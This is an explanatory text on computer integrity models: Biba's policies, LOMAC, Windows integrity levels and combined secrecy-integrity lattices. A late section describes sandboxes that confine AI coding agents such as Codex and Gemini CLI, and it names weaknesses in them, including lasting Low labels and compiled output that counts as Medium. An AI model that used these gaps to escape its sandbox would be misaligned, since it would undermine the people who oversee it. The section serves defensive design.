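An object's corruption level is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have been used to modify it. This is a worst-case estimate, so a program that opens a Low file and ignores its contents still passes the Low mark on to everything it writes afterwards. Biba noted that tracing which data the program actually used could refine the estimate.

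Corruption levels fall just as labels do under the object variant of the low-water-mark policy. This does less harm because no access depends on corruption levels, but once most files are marked Low, an administrator can learn very little from the marks.

### Programs that check for themselves

The *ring policy* keeps the modify and invoke rules of strict integrity but drops the observe rule, so any subject may read any object. Levels are fixed.

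Biba named the ring policy after the protection rings of the Multics hardware, which divided each process into eight levels of privilege. The hardware could also restrict reading, which the ring policy does not. It let less privileged programs call more privileged ones through approved entry points called gates, whereas the ring policy forbids any call to a subject at a higher level.

Under the ring policy, a High program can read the Low bulletin and copy a false report from it into the High route database, so the result about paths no longer holds. Biba required each program to validate what it reads, and wrote that some form of program verification must ensure this. Because running a program counts as observing it, the logistics program may also run Harry's subroutine, which can then change High files. Biba left protection against this to programming conventions or to checks by the user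 when the program runs, such as confirming that a library routine is the right one.

The ring policy stops direct sabotage but not indirect sabotage. Biba compared replacing strict integrity with the ring policy to dropping the star-property.

Biba's plan for the Multics security kernel shows how much care a program needs if it reads untrusted data. The kernel has to accept arguments from user programs, which may be malicious. It therefore has to check two things:

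- The argument must be in an object that the caller itself may access. Otherwise, a user program could trick the kernel into using its greater privileges on the caller's behalf.
- The value must be one that the kernel's specification allows, because the proof that the kernel is correct depends on this.

Biba suggested that the kernel copy the arguments into its own protected memory when the call begins, so that a user program could not change them after the check. He also wanted the kernel to avoid any library routine that software outside the kernel could modify. Under the ring policy, every High program that reads Low data needs similar precautions.

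### One program under five policies

Suppose a High program tries to read a Low download and then write a High configuration file. In Biba's class names, the program and the configuration file are Top Secret and the download is Confidential. For the audit policy, assume that each corruption level starts equal to the corresponding integrity level.

| Policy | Read | Program afterwards | Write | File afterwards | Meaning of the file's label |
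|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | refused | High | allowed | High | No lower-level data has reached the file. |
| Low-water mark for subjects | allowed | Low | refused | High | No lower-level data has reached the file. |
| Low-water mark for objects | allowed | Low | allowed | Low | Low data may have reached the file. |
| Audit | allowed | High, with corruption level Low | allowed | High, with corruption level Low | The file is important, but Low data may have reached it. |
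| Ring | allowed | High | allowed | High | Only High programs can change the file, and its quality depends on their checks. |

The configuration file is labelled High under both strict integrity and the ring policy, but the label guarantees less under the ring policy. Under strict integrity, another High program can rely on the file without knowing which program wrote it, if the labels were right to begin with. Under the ring policy, the file may contain text copied straight from the download, so a program that reads it has to trust every High program that could have written to it.

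The order of accesses matters only under some policies. If the program writes the configuration file and then reads the download, the low-water-mark policy for subjects allows both, but strict integrity still refuses the read.

The low-water mark for subjects allows every sequence of reads and writes that strict integrity allows, because a program's level drops only when it reads something below that level. The ring policy allows every sequence that the low-water mark allows, because a program's original level always dominates its current one. Yet the table shows that a more permissive policy can leave a program able to do less. Strict integrity refuses the read, so the program stays at High and can still write the file, whereas the low-water mark allows the read and lowers the program's level, so it can no longer write the file.

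In the object variant, the configuration file's label no longer shows how important the file is. It now shows the quality of the file, which may be just as important as before. *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) gives system logs as an example of files that need both kinds of label. Programs that communicate with the network write to the logs, so the contents may be contaminated. But the logs still need protection, because an attacker who breaks in through the web server may try to alter them.

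Their protection system for Linux therefore keeps two records for each file. The ordinary file permissions show whether the file needs protection, and a spare permission bit shows whether a low-integrity program has written to it. A low-integrity program may not change a protected file, even one that such a program has already written to, unless an explicit exception allows it. Biba's audit policy also keeps two labels but doesn't enforce either of them.

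### What each policy assumes about bad input

A High label on a program indicates that someone trusts it to work correctly. According to the Purdue University slides, this could mean several things, and each of Biba's policies depends on a different meaning.

Strict integrity assumes that a High program produces High output if all its input is High. It assumes nothing about how the program handles lower-integrity input, because the program never receives any. Low data therefore can't trigger a bug in a High program.

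The low-water mark for subjects assumes that a program adds no errors of its own but may pass on errors in its input. If a High program reads Middle data, its output should be good enough for Middle, so the system lets it write at that level or lower. The object variant and the audit policy make the same assumption, since they also base the integrity level of a program's output on the lowest-integrity data it has read.

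The ring policy makes a much stronger assumption, that a High program produces High output from any input, however bad. This may be reasonable for a small program that accepts only a number between 1 and 100, but it is hard to justify for a program that reads complicated files from strangers. Li and colleagues designed their system assuming that programs contain bugs that attackers can exploit with malicious input.

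A designer can make different assumptions about different programs. In the Linux system, a program normally drops to low integrity if it receives network traffic or reads a contaminated file. This would cause trouble for an administrator who logs in over the network, because the login server and every program started through it would drop to low integrity. The system therefore lets an administrator exempt named programs from one kind of demotion. The login server, for instance, may keep its level after receiving network traffic, but it still drops if it reads a contaminated file. The sample policy exempts only four programs: the login server and the software updater for network traffic, and a text editor and a file viewer for contaminated files. Each exemption applies the ring policy's assumption to one program and one kind of input.

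### Biba's recommendation

Biba recommended strict integrity for the Multics programs outside the kernel. If an installation found it too cumbersome, he suggested the ring policy. If even that was too restrictive, the secrecy rules could provide some integrity protection by letting subjects modify only objects at their own security level. This is the stricter Multics rule, which does not solve the route database problem. For a benign environment where none of these was practical, he suggested the audit policy.

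Biba chose strict integrity partly because it gave "the greatest practicable protection", above all against Trojan horses. The ring policy lacks this protection, but the low-water mark for subjects provides it and, by Biba's own theorems, makes the same guarantee about paths as strict integrity. He objected to the low-water mark because changing levels would make programs awkward to write and use.

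That objection is plausible, but Biba reported no trial of either policy. Strict integrity is awkward too, since a program that needs one Low file cannot work at High. Somebody has to know in advance that it will need the file and start it at Low. Under the low-water-mark policy, the program's level drops automatically when it reads the file.

Experience with changing labels helps only a little in choosing between the two. According to Landwehr, users of ADEPT-50 found its interface acceptable, but part of his information came from Weissman and a colleague at the company that built it. The high-water mark also never stopped a job from writing to a file, so users could not lock themselves out. The Linux system is a closer test because its programs do lose access when their level drops. Li and colleagues ran it for a few months on a server that provided web, file-sharing and other services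 to their research group, and found that they needed only a few exceptions. This suggests that lockouts are manageable on a server whose administrators know which programs to exempt, though the group was testing its own design.

Biba also preferred strict integrity for its simplicity. A simple rule that applies everywhere is easier to understand and verify, and he expected that the method developed for verifying the kernel's secrecy rules would also work for strict integrity. He cited Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result about tables of permissions, which is a good argument against arbitrary tables but not against the low-water mark, whose guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Strict integrity is still easier to implement than the low-water mark, because a program's level never changes and the system never has to withdraw access to an open file. On simplicity alone, however, the ring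 policy would be the best choice, because it has one fewer rule.

Biba recommended strict integrity but thought it would be most useful where programs share data and code at several levels. If everything they share is at the highest level, the observe rule lets every program read it, and ordinary permission lists may be enough to protect the shared files.

The ring policy is a risky alternative to strict integrity. Strict integrity is most likely to be cumbersome where High programs often need Low data, and those are the programs exposed to indirect sabotage. Biba acknowledged that the ring policy gives no effective protection against indirect sabotage. It makes sense where someone has verified how the High programs handle their input. Otherwise, the low-water mark for subjects would be safer, because a program that has read bad data may stop working but cannot damage High files.

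Biba acknowledged that the audit policy prevents nothing and only alerts an administrator to a possible compromise afterwards. But if a download turns out to be malicious, the policy's corruption levels narrow down which files it could have affected, so an administrator can inspect those files or restore them from backups. Strict integrity and the ring policy don't provide this information.

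## How do LOMAC and Windows put Biba's ideas into practice?

Biba rejected the low-water mark policy because he expected changing levels to make programs awkward to write and use. LOMAC, a Linux security module that Timothy Fraser of NAI Labs first described in 2000, applied the policy to ordinary machines. Windows has given every process an integrity level since Windows Vista in 2007, but it does not enforce Biba's ban on reading less trustworthy data.

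### LOMAC's two levels

By 2001 several projects had added mandatory controls to Unix, but few people used them. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) suggested that the controls put people off because they broke existing software, gave administrators more work or changed how people used their machines. An administrator could load LOMAC into an unmodified Linux 2.2 kernel, and it needed no site-specific configuration.

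LOMAC has two integrity levels. The High level contains the system's own programs, libraries, configuration files and background processes. The Low level contains users' files, downloads and any program that communicates over the network. A file's level never changes. A process starts at the level of the process that created it, and may fall from High to Low but never rise. Two rules apply:

1. A Low process may not write, truncate or delete a High file, or send a signal to a High process.
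2. When a High process reads a Low file, as data or as program code, LOMAC demotes the process to Low.

LOMAC uses Biba's low-water mark for subjects. It treats every network interface as a Low file, so a web server drops to Low when it receives its first message, which is also the first moment a stranger could take it over.

Demotion also sorts users into levels without a list of their names. When someone logs in, the High login program starts a shell, the program that runs typed commands. An ordinary user's shell immediately reads its settings from the user's home directory, which is Low, so the shell drops to Low and everything the user starts from it is Low too. The Unix administrator account, root, has its settings in a High directory, so its shell stays High until it reads something Low.

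Linux permissions let root change almost any file, but LOMAC ignores who the user is. According to NAI Labs' web page *LOMAC*, a Low process running as root has no more power than any other Low process. An attacker who takes over a Low web server running as root therefore can't plant a Trojan horse among the system programs. The attacker can still destroy users' documents or kill other servers, because LOMAC does not protect Low processes and files from one another.

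### Levels from path names

LOMAC uses a list of 25 rules to assign levels to path names, and stores no labels on disk. The rule with the longest matching path applies. For example, three rules might make everything High by default, everything in `/home` Low, and everything in `/home/httpd` High. Tom's letter in `/home/tom` would then be Low, and the website's pages in `/home/httpd` would be High.

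LOMAC's rules roughly separate root's files from everyone else's. When LOMAC stops an ordinary user from changing a file, the normal Linux permissions would usually have done the same. As a result, LOMAC causes users little disruption, but it also gives their own files little protection.

Some directories don't fit a scheme based on path names. Many programs keep temporary files in `/tmp`, and LOMAC's rules make every file there Low. Text editors and compilers that depend on temporary files therefore could not run at High.

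In early versions, a process could also get LOMAC to approve the path name of a permitted file, then change the name in memory before the kernel read it. Fraser fixed this by having LOMAC copy the name before checking it and pass the copy to the kernel. Biba had planned the same precaution for arguments to the Multics kernel.

### How LOMAC deals with lockout

LOMAC compares levels at every read and write, so a demoted program cannot keep writing to a High file it already has open. But a program can also map a file into its memory and change it there without making further requests to the kernel. Version 1.1.0 did not control these changes, shared memory or message queues, so it did not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always run.

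Pipes caused a different problem. A Unix pipe carries the output of one program to the input of another. Fraser (2000), in *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, a message to the developers of a secure version of FreeBSD, described what happened in early prototypes when he used the program `less` to page through a list of processes from `ps`:

1. Both programs started at High, connected by a High pipe.
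2. `ps` read some Low information about the running processes, and LOMAC demoted it to Low.
3. `ps` tried to write the list to the pipe, and LOMAC refused because the pipe was High.
4. `less` received nothing and showed an empty screen.

Fraser solved this by treating a *process group*, the set of processes that carry out one command line, as a single subject. When `ps` reads Low information, LOMAC demotes `less` along with it. The pipe has no level, and only members of the group may use it. The list now reaches the screen. Biba's guarantee about paths still holds, because once any member has read Low data, no member can write to a High file.

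The drawback is that a program can lose its level because of something another program read. The solution worked well for command lines that people typed, but some jobs started by cron, the Unix scheduler, used pipes in ways that caused trouble. By September 2000 Fraser was testing a version that gave pipes their own levels.

Process groups do not solve the problem for a single program that reads a Low file and then can't save its work. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a Linux module that Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab presented in 2014, makes the failure happen earlier, when the program tries to open the file. SRFD tracks how information flows between programs and files. If a demotion would take away access that a program is already using, SRFD refuses to open the Low file, as strict integrity would. Otherwise it allows the read and demotes the program, as the low-water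 mark would. The lab argues that programs can handle a file that fails to open more gracefully than a write that suddenly stops working.

### Programs that LOMAC never demotes

Some programs have to carry Low data into High files. LOMAC has a short list of trusted programs that keep their level whatever they read:

- `pump` receives network settings from a server and writes them into the system's configuration files.
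- `syslogd` collects messages from Low programs and writes them to the High system log.
- `sshd` lets administrators log in over the network.
- `lup` copies a Low file, such as a downloaded software update, into the High part of the system.

The exemption only prevents demotion. If an ordinary user runs `lup`, it starts at Low and, like any other Low program, cannot change High files.

Like the ring policy, LOMAC relies on these programs to handle bad input safely. If an attacker exploits a bug in one of them while it runs at High, LOMAC won't protect the system. The exemption for `sshd` can also keep the programs it starts at High. For example, a remote administrator's shell stays High because commands sent over the network reach it through `sshd` and a High terminal device, never directly.

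Copying a file with `lup` raises the integrity label of its contents, which is called *endorsement*. Fraser assumed that an administrator would check the file by hand first, but LOMAC cannot verify that anyone did.

### Did people notice LOMAC?

Fraser measured how much LOMAC slowed the machine down:

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 3.1% |
| Serving web pages | 0.3% |
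| Copying files in 4,096-byte pieces | 2.8% |
| Copying files in 256-byte pieces | 9.5% |
| Switching between processes that share a pipe | 16.4% |
| Starting programs | 16.4% |

With LOMAC, the kernel took 278 seconds to compile instead of 270. The difference for the web server was smaller than the variation between runs. Starting programs was slow partly because LOMAC compared each path with its rules one at a time and needed 25 comparisons for common directories such as `/bin`. Fraser had not yet tried to make it faster.

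Nobody had formally studied LOMAC's usability, but Fraser reported an anecdote. The chief scientist of NAI Labs ran LOMAC on his workstation until a serious bug forced him to turn it off. On 31 January 2001 Fraser fixed the bug, reinstalled LOMAC and forgot to tell anyone. The scientist, an experienced user, did not notice for 11 days, until Fraser happened to mention it.

The scientist used the machine only lightly during those days, so the result is weak evidence. It also follows from LOMAC's design. An ordinary user drops to Low, the lowest level, at login and stays there, so most of the awkwardness falls on administrators. An earlier version had a middle level for most users' files and an internal network. That version protected more of the system, but users had to run one text editor for Middle files and another for Low ones. Fraser left the middle level out of the later prototype because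 LOMAC was supposed to be almost invisible. Biba's objection to changing levels still seems right for people who work at several levels, though LOMAC shows that most users don't need to.

### The FreeBSD modules

LOMAC survives in FreeBSD, a free Unix system, as a module called `mac_lomac`. The module first appeared in FreeBSD 5.0 and is still in the manual for version 15.0. An administrator has to compile it into the kernel or load it at boot. Its manual page dates from February 2012, which suggests that the module has changed little since. The manual also lists a related module, `mac_biba`, which uses fixed levels instead of demotion.

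Instead of two levels, `mac_lomac` has numerical grades from 0 to 65,535, and higher grades mean greater integrity. Each process has an active grade and a range of grades among which it may move. There are two comparisons:

- A process may modify an object if the top of the process's range is at least as high as the object's grade.
- A process that reads an object is demoted if its active grade is higher than the object's grade. Its active grade and the top of its range then both fall to the object's grade.

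Suppose a process has an active grade of 10 and a range containing only 10. If it reads a file at grade 5, it falls to 5 and can no longer modify a file at grade 10. Now suppose its active grade is 5 and its range runs from 5 to 10. Reading the same file causes no demotion, because the process is already at grade 5. The top of its range is still 10, so it can still modify the file at grade 10. A wide range works as a limited exemption, like the separate levels for viewing and altering in Bell's version of the secrecy model.

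The module can also withdraw a demoted process's access to shared files that the process has mapped into memory. This addresses the gap in the Linux version if the administrator has turned on the relevant settings.

### Levels and checks in Windows

Ordinary Windows permissions belong to users, so every program Dick runs can change every file he can change. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that integrity levels separate programs running under the same account, so that code from the internet cannot alter the user's files or interfere with other programs. Microsoft also calls the mechanism Mandatory Integrity Control.

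Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* defines these levels, with their values in hexadecimal:

| Level | Value | Typical processes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | 0x0000 | processes of anonymous users |
| Low | 0x1000 | a web browser designed to run with few rights |
| Medium | 0x2000 | most programs that people run |
| High | 0x3000 | programs running with full administrator rights |
| System | 0x4000 | Windows services |

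The gaps between the values leave room for more levels. Windows has no integrity compartments, so any two levels are comparable.

An administrator normally works at Medium too. At login, Windows gives the administrator two sets of credentials, one at Medium and one at High, and uses the High set only for tasks that the administrator approves. User Account Control (UAC) is the feature that prompts for this approval.

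When a process tries to open an object, Windows takes these steps:

1. It looks up the object's integrity label. If there is none, it treats the object as Medium.
2. If the process's level is below the object's, it rules out the kinds of access that the label forbids to lower processes.
3. It compares the remaining access with the object's ordinary permissions.

The integrity check comes first, so ordinary permissions cannot restore access that the label forbids. Flags on the label determine what the check forbids:

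- *No write up* stops lower processes from modifying the object. Every object has this flag by default.
- *No read up* stops lower processes from reading the object. Windows sets it on processes, whose memory may contain passwords.
- *No execute up* restricts execute access. Windows uses it to stop lower programs from connecting to components that run at a higher level.

"No write up" is Biba's modify rule, and "no execute up" resembles his invoke rule. "No read up" protects secrets, as Bell–LaPadula's simple security rule does. It differs from Biba's observe rule, which would stop a process from reading *less* trustworthy data.

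Windows treats unlabelled objects as Medium, which protects almost everything on the disk from Low programs. Files that High programs create also default to Medium. Microsoft chose this because all of an administrator's programs run at High when UAC is off. If the documents they created were High too, the administrator's Medium programs could not open them once UAC was on again. Because of this default, ordinary permissions, not integrity labels, protect most system files from Medium programs.

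A new process usually gets the level of the process that started it. If the program's file has a lower label, the new process gets that level instead. In Microsoft's example, a Medium command prompt starts `lowcalc.exe`, which is labelled Low, so the calculator runs at Low. This is a limited form of the low-water mark. It can't lock a program out of files it is using, because Windows sets the level before the program runs. But the labels of other files the program reads don't affect its level. If Dick uses a Medium program to run a script from a Low file, the program stays at Medium.

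### A browser at Low and a word processor at Medium

Internet Explorer, the browser that came with Windows Vista, ran in a Protected Mode. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, a *broker* process at Medium integrity checked a site's address and started a separate browser process at Low integrity to display the site. Microsoft designed Protected Mode assuming that an attacker had already taken over the browser process.

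Suppose a malicious web page takes over the browser and tries to overwrite a letter in Dick's documents folder. The letter has no integrity label, so Windows treats it as Medium. The browser process is Low and the letter has the default flag, so the integrity check blocks the write, even though Dick's ordinary permissions would have allowed it. The same check stops the attacker from planting a program that starts whenever Dick logs in. A Microsoft blog post lists the few places where the browser could write, including its own temporary folder and the user's cookies and favourites.

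The attacker can still read the letter and send it over the internet. Microsoft did not set "no read up" on users' files, partly because people upload pictures and other files through their browsers.

Suppose the hijacked browser saves a report in its temporary folder. Windows automatically labels the report Low, since otherwise the browser could not reopen it to add to it. Dick opens the report in a word processor running at Medium. The word processor's level is higher than the report's, so none of the flags apply, and Windows opens the file and leaves the word processor at Medium. If the report contains malformed data that triggers a bug in the word processor, the attacker's code runs at Medium and can overwrite the letter.

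Under strict integrity, the word processor could not have opened the report. Under the low-water mark policy, it could have opened the report but would have been demoted to Low, so the attack could not have reached the letter. Windows does neither, which makes it closest to the ring policy. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows doesn't enforce strict integrity. Its design assumes that programs either run at a low level when they handle untrusted data or verify the data before using it, but Windows doesn't enforce this. Biba attached the same condition to the ring policy.

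Programmers can try to meet the condition by checking a program before it runs. *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani, 2008) presents a method that keeps untrusted values out of objects with trusted contents, whatever untrusted code is running on the machine. The method relies on some of Windows's access checks and shows that others are redundant. Such a guarantee applies only to programs that pass the check.

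A file can also reach Dick without its Low label. In Protected Mode the broker, a Medium process, handled the "Save as" dialog instead of the browser. Files that a Medium process creates have no explicit label by default, so they count as Medium unless the process or the folder specifies something lower. When a downloaded file counts as Medium, its integrity label no longer shows that the contents came from the web.

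Microsoft's blog post calls the mechanism "a form of the Biba model", while its longer documentation says that Vista does not try to implement any earlier model. Each is partly right, because Windows applies Biba's rule for writing but not its rule for reading.

### Why Microsoft did not use the low-water mark

Microsoft's engineers knew about demotion, since Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Resources* lists LOMAC alongside Biba's report. They objected to it because of open files. Windows checks a program's access when the program opens an object, and the program then keeps a *handle* for later reads and writes. If a High program with many handles suddenly became Low, Windows would have to close its handles to higher objects, which could seriously disrupt the program. If Windows left them open, other Low programs could tamper with the demoted program and use its handles to reach High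 objects.

LOMAC avoids this by checking every read and write, but programs running under it can fail to save their work. Fraser could accept such failures on a system where most users stay at Low. Microsoft, however, had to support a huge number of existing programs that ran at Medium and regularly opened files from the internet. Under the low-water mark, Dick's word processor might have been unable to save his letter after opening one attachment.

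### Ways around the levels

Reading bad data is only one way for a lower program to affect a higher one. Microsoft's documentation describes several others:

- *Requests to services.* Integrity levels do not restrict most forms of communication between processes, including remote procedure calls, which let one program ask another to do something. A service that accepts requests from Low programs has to check them carefully, or a Low program can get it to make changes on its behalf. This is also a danger for a browser's broker.
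- *Shared settings.* A High program may read settings that the user's Medium programs can change. Malware at Medium can then influence what the High program does without writing to any High object.
- *The screen and the clipboard.* Windows blocks messages that would change a higher program's window, but programs at all levels share the clipboard. A lower program can also paint over a higher program's window and so mislead the user.
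- *Stopping programs.* The labels leave lower processes the right to terminate higher ones, if ordinary permissions allow it. LOMAC forbids this.

Many of these gaps are deliberate, because people expect to copy and paste between programs and open downloaded files. Microsoft wrote that the mechanism "is not intended as an application sandbox", but that developers could use it as one of several tools for restricting a program.

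Microsoft publishes a list of *security boundaries*, the separations between programs or users that it intends to repair with security updates when someone finds a way across. The list, as revised in May 2026, does not include integrity levels, and Microsoft says that unlisted components are not boundaries. Bypassing UAC does not qualify for an update by default either. An attack from Low to Medium might still qualify if it crosses a listed boundary, such as the one between processes.

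One boundary on the list is AppContainer, a newer Windows sandbox that gives each program only the capabilities it needs. Current browsers also combine integrity levels with other restrictions. According to the design document for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, the browser's most restrictive sandbox runs processes at the Untrusted level, removes all their privileges and strips the group memberships that would give them access to files. Without those privileges and memberships, Windows refuses a process access to nearly every existing object, so the integrity label is a second line of defence.

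### Confining AI coding agents on Windows

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, normally with all the programmer's permissions. Integrity levels seem like a natural way to confine one. The agent could run at Low, and only its *workspace*, the current project's folder, would be labelled Low so that the agent could write there.

OpenAI considered this for Codex, its coding agent, but decided against it. Wiesen explained in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026) that every Low process can write to a Low workspace, not just Codex. A hijacked browser running at Low could then alter the programmer's source code. AppContainer didn't suit Codex either, because it works best for programs whose needs are known in advance, and an agent may run almost any tool.

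OpenAI instead created an artificial Windows identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to write to the workspace. Commands from Codex can write to a file only if both the account they run under and this identity have permission. Other Low programs lack the identity, so this permission doesn't let them write to the workspace. The sandbox also denies Codex write access to a few folders inside the workspace, such as the one where the version-control program Git keeps its records. To control network access as well, Codex now runs its commands under separate user accounts, so that the Windows firewall can block one of them from the internet.

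Biba's compartments could have solved the problem that OpenAI found with Low workspaces. Suppose Codex and the workspace are at (Low, {Codex}), a hijacked browser is at (Low, {}), and the programmer's own tools are at (Medium, {Codex}). Under the modify rule, Codex and the programmer's tools can change the workspace, but the browser cannot, because it lacks the compartment. Codex cannot change a document at (Medium, {}). Windows levels have no compartments, so OpenAI had to get the same effect from ordinary permissions.

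Google took the approach that OpenAI rejected for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the native Windows sandbox puts a Low label on the files and folders the agent needs to write to, but skips system folders such as `C:\Windows`. The labels remain after the session ends, so other Low programs with the user's permissions can still write to those files until someone resets the labels.

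One benefit of the lasting labels is that if the agent creates a program file, the file is Low, and Windows will run it at Low even when the programmer starts it. But the protection is easy to lose. If the agent writes source code and the programmer compiles it with a Medium compiler that saves the result in an ordinary folder, the new program counts as Medium. It can change any of the programmer's documents, although all its instructions came from a Low file.

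## How can secrecy and integrity labels work in one system?

LOMAC and Windows label programs and files for integrity but leave secrecy mostly to ordinary permissions. A military system needs labels for both, because an enemy may want to read a war plan or alter it.

### Why one label cannot do both jobs

The simplest design would give every subject and object a single label, L, and apply both sets of rules to it. In each line below, the first condition comes from the secrecy rules and the second from strict integrity:

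to observe: L(s) ≥ L(o) and L(o) ≥ L(s), so L(s) = L(o);
to modify: L(o) ≥ L(s) and L(s) ≥ L(o), so L(s) = L(o).

A subject could therefore use only the objects at its own level. An analyst working at Top Secret could not read an Unclassified weather forecast.

Sandhu calls this a trivial policy because no information ever moves from one level to another. It also breaks two of Denning's assumptions about flow. There is no lowest label whose information may go anywhere, and a program cannot combine material from two levels because no label would fit the result. The machine would behave like a set of separate computers, one for each level, the expensive arrangement the Air Force wanted to escape.

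### Biba's pair of labels

Biba's solution, in the MITRE report, was to compare pairs of labels. Let label(x) be the pair (level(x), il(x)), where level(x) is the secrecy label and il(x) the integrity label. With → again meaning "may flow to", the order on pairs is:

(c₁, i₁) → (c₂, i₂) if and only if c₂ ≥ c₁ and i₁ ≥ i₂.

Information may therefore move only where secrecy stays the same or rises and integrity stays the same or falls. This relation is a partial order, because each half of it is one:

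- Every pair may flow to itself, since c ≥ c and i ≥ i.
- If two pairs may flow to each other, then c₁ and c₂ dominate each other and so do i₁ and i₂, which makes the pairs identical.
- If (c₁, i₁) → (c₂, i₂) and (c₂, i₂) → (c₃, i₃), then c₃ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₁ and i₁ ≥ i₂ ≥ i₃, so (c₁, i₁) → (c₃, i₃).

The six rules for secrecy and integrity now reduce to three:

1. *Observe.* Subject s may observe object o only if label(o) → label(s).
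2. *Modify.* Subject s may modify object o only if label(s) → label(o).
3. *Invoke.* Subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if label(s₁) → label(s₂).

The first rule expands to level(s) ≥ level(o) and il(o) ≥ il(s), the two observe rules that Biba started with. The other two rules expand in the same way. One comparison of pairs therefore enforces both policies. Chaining the comparisons along a path shows that information cannot move to a lower secrecy level or a higher integrity level.

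Because of this result, Biba expected the method for verifying the kernel's secrecy rules to work for integrity too. The method needs only a partial order and access rules of this form.

The pairs also form a lattice. The join of two pairs consists of the join of their secrecy labels and the *meet* of their integrity labels. If a program combines a Secret map of High integrity with an Unclassified bulletin of Low integrity, the result is Secret and Low.

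### The smallest useful example

With two secrecy labels, public and secret, and two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, there are four pairs. Information may flow upward along the lines:

```
              secret, untrusted
              /               \
     secret, trusted     public, untrusted
              \               /
               public, trusted
```

Biba's route database belongs at the bottom because it is public and trusted: anyone may read it, and everyone relies on it. A war plan is secret and trusted, a stranger's web page is public and untrusted, and an unconfirmed report from a spy is secret and untrusted.

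Information may not flow from the war plan to the web page, because that would disclose the plan, or from the page to the plan, because that might corrupt it. A program that has to read both must run at the top level, secret and untrusted, and can write only to objects at that level.

There are 16 possible flows among the four pairs, counting flows from a pair to itself. The secrecy rules alone allow 12 of them, and the combined rules allow 9.

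### Is trusted data at the top or the bottom?

The diagram puts trusted data at the bottom, but Biba put it at the top. In Biba's order, "high" means reliable, just as a high clearance means that investigators have judged a person reliable. The drawback is that information flows up the secrecy order and down the integrity order, so anyone who combines the two has to remember which direction applies to each.

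Many modern papers instead draw both orders so that information flows upward. Sandhu's lecture slides do this, putting high secrecy at the top of the lattice and high integrity at the bottom. The join then gives the right label for any mixture of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses joins this way in a system that attaches both kinds of label to the data an AI agent handles. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data has to count as untrusted, and a join never lies below either of its inputs, so untrusted must be above trusted.

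Both conventions permit exactly the same accesses, but they reverse some terms. Biba's low-water mark becomes a high-water mark like the one in ADEPT-50, and a "high" integrity label may mean that nobody should rely on the data.

Secrecy labels can cause similar confusion. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists the people who may read a document. If a program combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result, so the join is the intersection of the lists, and a shorter list is a higher label. With military compartments, the join is the union, and a higher label has more compartments. It is safest to check which way information may flow in a paper before interpreting "high" and "low". Below, High integrity still means trusted, as in Biba's report.

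### What each combination of levels allows

Biba's report includes a table of the accesses that remain when both sets of rules apply. It follows directly from the observe and modify rules:

| | Subject lower in secrecy | Equal secrecy | Subject higher in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject lower in integrity** | nothing | observe | observe |
| **Equal integrity** | modify | observe and modify | observe |
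| **Subject higher in integrity** | modify | modify | nothing |

If the two secrecy labels are incomparable, or the two integrity labels are, the subject can do nothing.

Only the middle cell allows both reading and writing, which ordinary editing requires. The cell below it allows only writing, so a High program may write a notice into a Low file at its own secrecy level but may not open the file afterwards to check how the notice looks.

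In the bottom right cell, a subject that ranks above an object on both scales can neither read nor write it. Suppose a planning program is Secret and High, and a newsletter that any member of the public may read is Unclassified and Low. The secrecy rules let the program read the newsletter, but the star-property forbids it to write there. Strict integrity allows the write but forbids the read.

Secrecy rules alone would let a subject observe the object in six of the nine cells, while the combined rules allow this in four. The counts are the same for modifying. The stricter Multics rule for writing also removes the two "modify" entries in the left column.

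### Directories that nobody at the wrong level can open

These restrictions can block access to whole branches of a directory tree. A Multics process, for example, had to observe every directory above a file to reach it. Secrecy levels never fall on the way down the tree, and Biba required that integrity levels never rise.

Suppose subject s may observe object o, and d is a directory somewhere above o. Then:

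level(s) ≥ level(o) ≥ level(d), and il(d) ≥ il(o) ≥ il(s).

So s may also observe d, and a file that the labels let s read is never in a directory that they stop s from reading. But by the same argument, if s may not observe d, it may not observe anything below d.

Here is an example adapted from MITRE's report. A process is working at Secret with Middle integrity, and the directory `planning` contains three others:

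```
planning            Unclassified, High
├── bulletins       Unclassified, Low
├── war-plans       Top Secret, High
└── spy-reports     Top Secret, Low
```

The process may open `planning` and see the three names in it. It may not open `bulletins` because that directory's integrity is too low, even though the contents are Unclassified. It may not open `war-plans` because the secrecy level is too high. Access to `spy-reports` is denied because its secrecy level is too high and its integrity is too low. The process also cannot reach anything below these three directories, since the levels there only move further from its own.

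Biba concluded that the process could not access the third directory at all. The modify rule alone would allow a blind write there, because the directory is higher in secrecy and lower in integrity, but changing a Multics directory also involved reading it.

The user could start another process at Secret and Low, which could read the bulletins. A process at Top Secret and Low could read all three directories. But it could write only at Top Secret or above and only at Low, so it could not use what it learned from the bulletins to correct a war plan.

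The same restrictions can be useful when the branches belong to separate applications. Biba sketched a root directory with three applications below it, each at its own integrity level, so that a fault in a less critical application could not damage the files of the most critical one.

### Lipner's scheme for a commercial firm

By 1982 several computer systems were using lattice labels to protect classified information. Lipner (1982), in *Non-Discretionery Controls for Commercial Applications*, considered whether ordinary businesses could use them too. Lipner, who then worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, started from the way firms divide up work on their computers. The University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of lecture slides, lists five requirements:

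1. Users run existing production programs and do not write their own.
2. Programmers develop and test on a system that is not in production. If they need real data, they get it through a special process.
3. Installing a program in production also takes a special process.
4. The firm controls and audits that process.
5. Managers and auditors can see the state of the system and its logs.

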